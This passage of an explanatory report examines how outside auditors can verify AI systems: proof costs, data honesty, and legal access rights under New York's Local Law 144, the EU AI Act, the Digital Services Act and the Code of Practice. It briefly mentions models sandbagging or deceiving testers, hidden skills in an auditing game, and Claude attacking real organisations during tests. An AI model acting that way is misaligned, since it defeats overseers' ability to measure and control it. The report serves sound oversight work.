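Scoring job applicants also takes little computation. Goyal and colleagues trained a classifier about the size of one used for hiring. It multiplies 808 pairs of numbers to score one person, so scoring 2,000 applicants takes about 1.6 million multiplications. A language model needs roughly one multiplication per weight for each token. A model with 13 billion weights that attempts 100 hacking tasks, using 10,000 tokens on each, would need about 13 quadrillion multiplications, or about eight billion times as many as scoring the applicants.

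At 131 seconds per 512 tokens, proving that work would take about three days, and longer in practice because long transcripts need extra computation. A regulator might accept three days for one round of tests. But the most capable models are much larger, and auditors rarely stop after one round. They read the failures, rewrite the prompts, give the model better tools and run the tests again.

Fine-tuning makes the problem far worse because the company would have to prove every training step. Liang and colleagues cite an earlier system that needed 882 seconds to prove a single step for an image model with 10 million weights. At that rate, 10,000 steps would take 102 days. Their method avoids this by proving only how the finished model performs.

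Proofs would mainly stop a developer from secretly submitting a weaker model for the test. Even if they were free and instant, they would leave the auditor unsure what to conclude when a prompt fails, because a better one might succeed.

### Honest data and good tests

The employer that left 250 rejected women out of its file could produce a valid proof that the remaining records show equal selection rates. A commitment stops the employer from changing the file later, but doesn't show that the file was complete. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues acknowledge that ZkAudit doesn't protect against a company that manipulates its training data.

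*Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) shows that a valid proof on test data the company already knew may not hold for fresh data, so auditors must choose test data independently of the model. In Liang and colleagues' method, the company commits to its weights before the auditor picks the test. But the company then sees the test, so the auditor needs new questions for the next model.

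Cryptography can't correct a badly chosen measure either. The developer of the hospital software that Obermeyer and colleagues audited could have proved that its scores were calibrated for cost, but the software would still have underestimated how ill Black patients were. A model that underperforms on purpose will also do so inside an enclave, and the signed record will accurately show its low score.

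The company must also prove that it uses the audited model for its customers. FairProof is designed to prove this for every decision, but each proof takes 1.17 minutes, so 2,000 decisions would take 39 hours on one machine. The auditor still needs outside records, such as the applicants' own, to catch a company that overrides the model's decisions or leaves people out of its file.

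## What laws and codes entitle auditors to see

A developer can give an auditor safe access through a secured room or an enclave, but in most cases it can also refuse access. Brundage and colleagues write that companies typically grant access to non-public information through individually negotiated contracts. The public rarely sees the terms, and the company can influence when an assessment happens, what it covers and what the auditor publishes. Embedded evaluators work under such contracts, and the White House accord that mentions independent evaluation is voluntary.

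A law can strengthen the auditor's position by letting a public authority demand access and fine a company that refuses, or by requiring the company to give a private auditor access.

### New York City's hiring law

Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has barred employers from using certain automated tools for hiring or promotion unless an independent private auditor has tested the tool for bias within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the results.

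The auditor uses the impact ratio to compare selection rates by sex, by race and ethnicity, and by combinations of the two. If the tool scores candidates rather than selecting them, the auditor compares scoring rates instead. A group's scoring rate is the share of its members who score above the median for all candidates.

Scoring rates can be equal even when selection rates differ widely. Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply, and 500 of each score above the median. The impact ratio is then 1.0. But if the employer interviews only the 200 highest scorers, and 150 of them are men, women's selection rate is a third of men's.

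The law doesn't require data on who was qualified, so the auditor can't compare true-positive rates. It also doesn't set a minimum impact ratio, so an employer whose audit shows a ratio of 0.5 can publish the figure and keep using the tool, although other discrimination laws still apply.

The auditor normally needs the employer's records of past candidates, but Local Law 144 gives the auditor no right to them. An employer can rely on an audit that pools records from several employers using the same tool, provided it contributed its own records or has never used the tool. Suppose ten employers each assess 100 men and 100 women. Nine of them select 40 men and 36 women, and the tenth selects 40 men and 20 women. The pooled impact ratio is 0.86, which passes the four-fifths rule, but the tenth employer's ratio is 0.5.

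Groves and colleagues (2024), in *Auditing Work*, interviewed 16 experts and practitioners who had worked with the law. They found that auditors had great difficulty getting data from employers and from the vendors that make the tools, and that lobbying had narrowed the definition of a covered tool so far that most companies considered theirs exempt. Sixteen interviews can't establish how often auditors fail to get data. A larger study also suggests that the law has had little effect. Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, checked 391 employers and found published audits from only 18. The others may not have used a covered tool or may have decided the law didn't apply to them, and an outsider can't tell which.

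### Data first and parameters last in the EU's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act gives some outside auditors a legal right to see data and the model. These rights apply to "high-risk" systems, which include AI used in hiring, education and biometrics. They will have little practical effect for some time, because amendments known as the Digital Omnibus delayed the requirements that auditors would check. For stand-alone systems, the date moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026). Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Public authorities have until August 2030 for systems they already use, so a city with a model like Rotterdam's could have the longest to comply.

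The European Commission, the EU's executive, publishes the Act online article by article. Annex VII sets out what a notified body can see. A notified body is a testing organisation that a member state has approved to assess products before sale. Its access grows in steps:

1. It examines the technical documentation. Where its task requires this, it gets full access to the data sets that the provider used to train, validate and test the system.
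2. It can require more evidence or further tests. If the provider's own tests don't satisfy it, it must carry out adequate tests itself.
3. If all other reasonable means have proved insufficient, it can make a reasoned request for the trained model, including the relevant parameters. EU law on intellectual property and trade secrets still applies.

This order suits a fairness audit, which usually depends more on data than on weights. The provider must also let the notified body into the premises where it designs and tests the system, and must report planned changes that could affect compliance. A provider that follows these rules therefore can't pass with one model and quietly switch to another. The notified body also carries out periodic audits and can run further tests during them.

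However, most fairness audits would not involve a notified body. Under Article 43 as adopted in 2024, before the Omnibus amended it, providers of high-risk systems for hiring, education and credit check their own compliance. A provider of a biometric system needs a notified body if it hasn't fully applied the relevant technical standards; otherwise, it can choose to check its own compliance. Notified bodies can also see data and parameters when they assess AI in products that already need outside approval, such as many medical devices. The Commission can extend outside assessment to hiring and other fields, but it must consider whether enough qualified notified bodies exist.

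Annex VII also covers only the data used to develop the system. A vendor may have trained its hiring tool on other companies' old records. To calculate selection rates for an employer that bought the tool, the auditor needs that employer's records of its decisions about applicants, which the right to the vendor's data sets doesn't cover.

### Source code and undercover purchases

National authorities can investigate a hiring tool that no notified body has assessed. Article 74 of the EU AI Act gives them full access, where their task requires it, to the provider's documentation and its training, validation and testing data. They can also see the source code, but only if they need it to assess compliance and have either exhausted testing based on the provider's data and documents or found it insufficient. They must keep what they obtain confidential.

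Source code doesn't include a model's learned parameters. An authority could use the code and data to retrain the model, but the new model might treat groups differently from the original. Article 74 of the EU AI Act doesn't mention parameters, so a notified body has a clearer right to the trained model than an authority does.

The Act also preserves authorities' powers under the EU's 2019 regulation on market surveillance. They can make unannounced inspections and buy products under a cover identity, and Article 74 of the Act lets them do both remotely. An authority could pose as an ordinary customer and compare the product's answers with those the company gave officially. A company that had prepared a fairer model for its auditor would struggle to evade this check unless it recognised the undercover customer.

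The Omnibus may reduce the problem of missing group labels. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that the Omnibus extends the legal basis for processing some personal data to detect bias. A company that avoided recording race or disability for legal reasons may now have less reason to avoid it. But permission to process such data doesn't oblige the company to collect it or show it to an outsider.

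### Audits of large online platforms

Article 37 of the EU's Digital Services Act gives private auditors access to all relevant data and premises, but only at online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. These companies must pay for an independent audit at least once a year and answer the auditor's questions. The auditor must keep the company's information confidential.

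Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act lets regulators demand a platform's data and an explanation of how its algorithms work, including those that recommend content. Approved researchers can obtain internal data through a national regulator to study risks to society, including risks to fundamental rights. If a request would endanger the platform's security or trade secrets, the platform can ask the regulator to amend it, but must propose another way to provide suitable data.

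An auditor could use these rights to check whether a large social network shows job advertisements to men more often than to women, but not to examine an employer's screening tool. A right to data doesn't guarantee that the data is accurate. Researchers found that data from TikTok's official data interface didn't match what its public interface showed.

### The Commission's access to general-purpose models

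The AI Act gives the Commission the strongest powers over general-purpose models, the kind behind most chatbots and AI agents. Under Article 92, the Commission's AI Office can evaluate such a model to check for a breach of the Act when documents alone are insufficient, or to investigate EU-wide risks, particularly after an alert from the Act's scientific panel of independent experts. A request for access must state its legal basis, purpose and deadline, and the fines for refusing, which can reach 3% of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

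The Commission has been able to use these powers since 2 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). Article 92 mentions programming interfaces and source code but not weights. The Commission filled this gap with *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which took effect on 10 August. The regulation lists several forms of access the Commission may request:

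- the model's weights and source code;
- the infrastructure that hosts the model;
- the ability to inspect and modify the system's state during an interaction;
- any level of access that the provider's own employees have.

The access must suit the purpose of the evaluation, so the Commission can't demand weights for a question that a few hundred queries would answer. But it could obtain far more than any outside evaluator known to have tested a closed model. For example, METR's terms at Anthropic exclude the model's architecture, which the weights would largely reveal. The regulation doesn't mention helpful-only models or fine-tuning, but the Commission could fine-tune a model if it had the weights, and employee-level access would include a helpful-only version if employees could use one.

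The regulation also lets the Commission specify how quickly the model must respond and how many queries it must handle, so ordinary usage limits need not slow the Commission's tests. Providers must avoid technical restrictions that would materially impede an appropriate evaluation.

The Commission can also require the provider to disable logging of its access if necessary to protect the evaluation. This makes it harder for the provider to read secret test questions and train its next model on them. But logs can be important for safety. Anthropic searched the records of its cybersecurity tests and found that Claude had attacked real organisations. A Commission evaluator testing similar skills without the provider's logs would need to keep and monitor equivalent records.

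### Independent experts and trade secrets

The Commission can appoint outside experts to do this work, and so give a private evaluator much deeper access than it could get by contract. The Commission can choose these experts through an open call, keep a standing list, or appoint members of the scientific panel directly.

To judge an expert's independence, the Commission must consider shared ownership, management, staff and resources. It must also consider any contracts the expert has had with any provider, including the one under investigation, over at least the previous 12 months. These contracts could count against the most experienced evaluators. Apollo Research says it has worked with all the leading AI companies on pre-release tests, and METR has worked with several. The regulation doesn't automatically exclude them, but the Commission may have to choose between an expert with recent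 business ties to the industry and one with less experience of testing advanced models.

Experts must keep business secrets confidential and maintain security protocols, which the Commission must assess before appointing them. A provider can object that an expert doesn't meet the Act's criteria. The Commission can end the appointment if the expert fails to protect confidential information, or if new circumstances cast serious doubt on the expert's independence.

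These rules don't remove the risk that someone steals an expert's copy of the weights. The regulation doesn't require the Commission to take a copy, so the Commission could avoid that risk by having the expert work on the provider's servers.

### The Code of Practice

The Commission's powers are meant for particular investigations. Evaluators who test models before release rely more on the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), which has a chapter on safety and security. In a statement in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Act Documents*, the chapter's lead drafters call the Code a voluntary tool for complying with the Act. A company that doesn't sign must still comply with the Act, but can show that it complies in another way.

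According to the Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), companies that sign must have qualified independent evaluators test their models for systemic risks, unless a company has already shown that its model is comparably safe or has failed to find evaluators after reasonable efforts. The evaluators must follow strict security and confidentiality rules.

Published accounts of the Code differ on what independent evaluators can see. Appendix 3.4 covers resources for evaluations, and Appendix 3.5 covers independent evaluators. In its summary of the two appendices, the Future of Life Institute says independent evaluators should get adequate access, such as to activations, gradients, logits, chain of thought and the model versions with the fewest safety measures. Hurel and colleagues also say the Code commits companies to give outsiders access to internal components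 and versions without safety mitigations where appropriate. But Apollo Research describes the access in Appendix 3.4 as the standard for in-house evaluators, and asks for guidelines on what Appendix 3.5 requires for outsiders.

If Apollo Research is right, a company could study a model's activations itself while only letting outsiders query the model. The broader reading gives evaluators a better argument for access to activations but doesn't guarantee it. Charnock and colleagues note that the Code calls for "appropriate" access without explaining what this means in practice. The word can refer to best practice, the state of the art or more innovative methods, which they match to AL1, AL2 and AL3. A company and an evaluator can therefore both accept the Code but disagree about whether a chat interface is enough.

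The Code's other requirements support deeper access. According to Apollo Research, Appendix 3.2 requires companies to draw out a model's abilities in ways that minimise the risk that the model deceives its testers, including by sandbagging. In AISI's auditing game, fine-tuning recovered hidden skills much better than new prompts did, so a company that takes the requirement seriously has good reason to use fine-tuning and to let outside evaluators use it too.

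Charnock and colleagues also describe AEF-1, a 2025 standard for outside evaluations that requires "sufficient technical access to assess the specific system characteristics being evaluated". This requirement usefully ties access to the auditor's question, but the company and the auditor still have to agree on what is sufficient.

### Twenty business days

The Code is more specific about time, describing at least 20 business days as appropriate for most model evaluations. Charnock and colleagues report that AISI and Apollo Research had less than a week to evaluate Claude Sonnet 4.5, though elsewhere in the same paper they say one week. Even a full working week would be a quarter of the 20 days the Code describes.

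The short period doesn't prove that Anthropic broke the rules. The company released Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, after the Code's publication but almost a year before the Commission could enforce the Act's rules for such models. It might also have qualified for the exception for comparably safe models.

Charnock and colleagues argue that evaluators with one to three weeks can often find only obvious vulnerabilities. With more time, they can also fix errors and repeat failed runs. Lack of time was one reason AISI's blue team wrongly cleared Oak.

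Longer evaluations can delay a release and take up the company's staff time. The model may also change so much during the 20 days that the results no longer apply to the released version. A company could give evaluators an early version to build their tests on and the final version to measure. This would work only if evaluators had enough time to repeat the important tests on the final version.

### State laws and bills in the United States

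The main US state laws on advanced AI rely on disclosure. California's SB 53, which the governor signed in September 2025, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and report how much outside evaluators were involved in their risk assessments. A developer can comply by reporting that an evaluator had only limited involvement. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, similarly relies on published frameworks and incident reports. Neither law gives a private evaluator a right to a particular level of access.

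Two California bills introduced in 2025 took other approaches. AB 1405, as introduced, would require AI auditors to register with the state and let people report auditors' misconduct. This could help companies and the public identify trustworthy auditors, but registration wouldn't entitle auditors to see anything. SB 813, as introduced, would let the attorney general approve private bodies to certify AI models. Developers of certified models would gain a defence against some lawsuits. This would give developers a reason to grant the certifying body access, but they could still refuse.

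Governments can also set terms as customers. Apollo Research suggests that governments use standard evaluation requirements when they buy advanced AI for high-stakes work, and points to provisions in the 2026 US defence authorisation act that could support this. Brundage and colleagues also recommend including audits in public procurement. This would give the buyer considerable influence, but only over companies that want the contract.

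Brundage and colleagues also want "safe harbors", which are legal protections for good-faith researchers who follow accepted practices. These would be most useful to auditors who test a public product without the company's permission. For instance, an auditor who imitates ordinary users to check for fairwashing may break the product's terms of service. A safe harbor could protect that auditor from legal action, but wouldn't give them any internal data.

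### Access rights compared with auditors' questions

The table compares what different auditors can demand with what they would still lack.

| Auditor | Can the auditor demand access? | Deepest access | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bias auditor under Local Law 144 | No | Whatever the employer and vendor supply | No right to records; no data on who was qualified |
| Notified body under the AI Act | Yes | Development data, then the model and its parameters | Under the 2024 text, no role in assessing hiring tools |
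| National authority under the AI Act | Yes | Development data, then source code | No explicit right to parameters in Article 74 |
| Platform auditor under the Digital Services Act | Yes | All relevant data and premises | Covers only the largest platforms and search engines |
| The Commission and its experts | Yes | Weights and employee-level access | Limited to investigations under Article 92 |
| Outside evaluator under the Code of Practice | No | Possibly activations, gradients and less restricted versions | "Appropriate" access is undefined |

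In New York City, a private auditor of a hiring tool has to report on an employer's decisions but can't compel the employer to provide the records. In the EU, a national authority will be able to compel a hiring tool's vendor to provide its development data, but those data may not include the employer's decisions. To compare true-positive rates, an auditor needs evidence about the qualifications of people the employer rejected, and neither arrangement reliably supplies it. Lawmakers could require employers to keep decision records and give an approved auditor a random sample of rejected applications for experts to assess. The auditor wouldn't need access to the model's weights but would have to protect sensitive personal data.

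For advanced models, the Commission can request almost everything a dangerous-capability evaluation might need. But the private evaluators who do much of the testing before release can't use that power unless the Commission appoints them. If a company refuses to let them fine-tune a model, they can decline the evaluation or, where their contract allows it, publish the refusal. The Commission could help them without a new law by publishing guidelines on appropriate access under the Code, as Apollo Research has asked. The guidelines could adopt Apollo's proposal that outside evaluators should generally get the same access as in-house ones.
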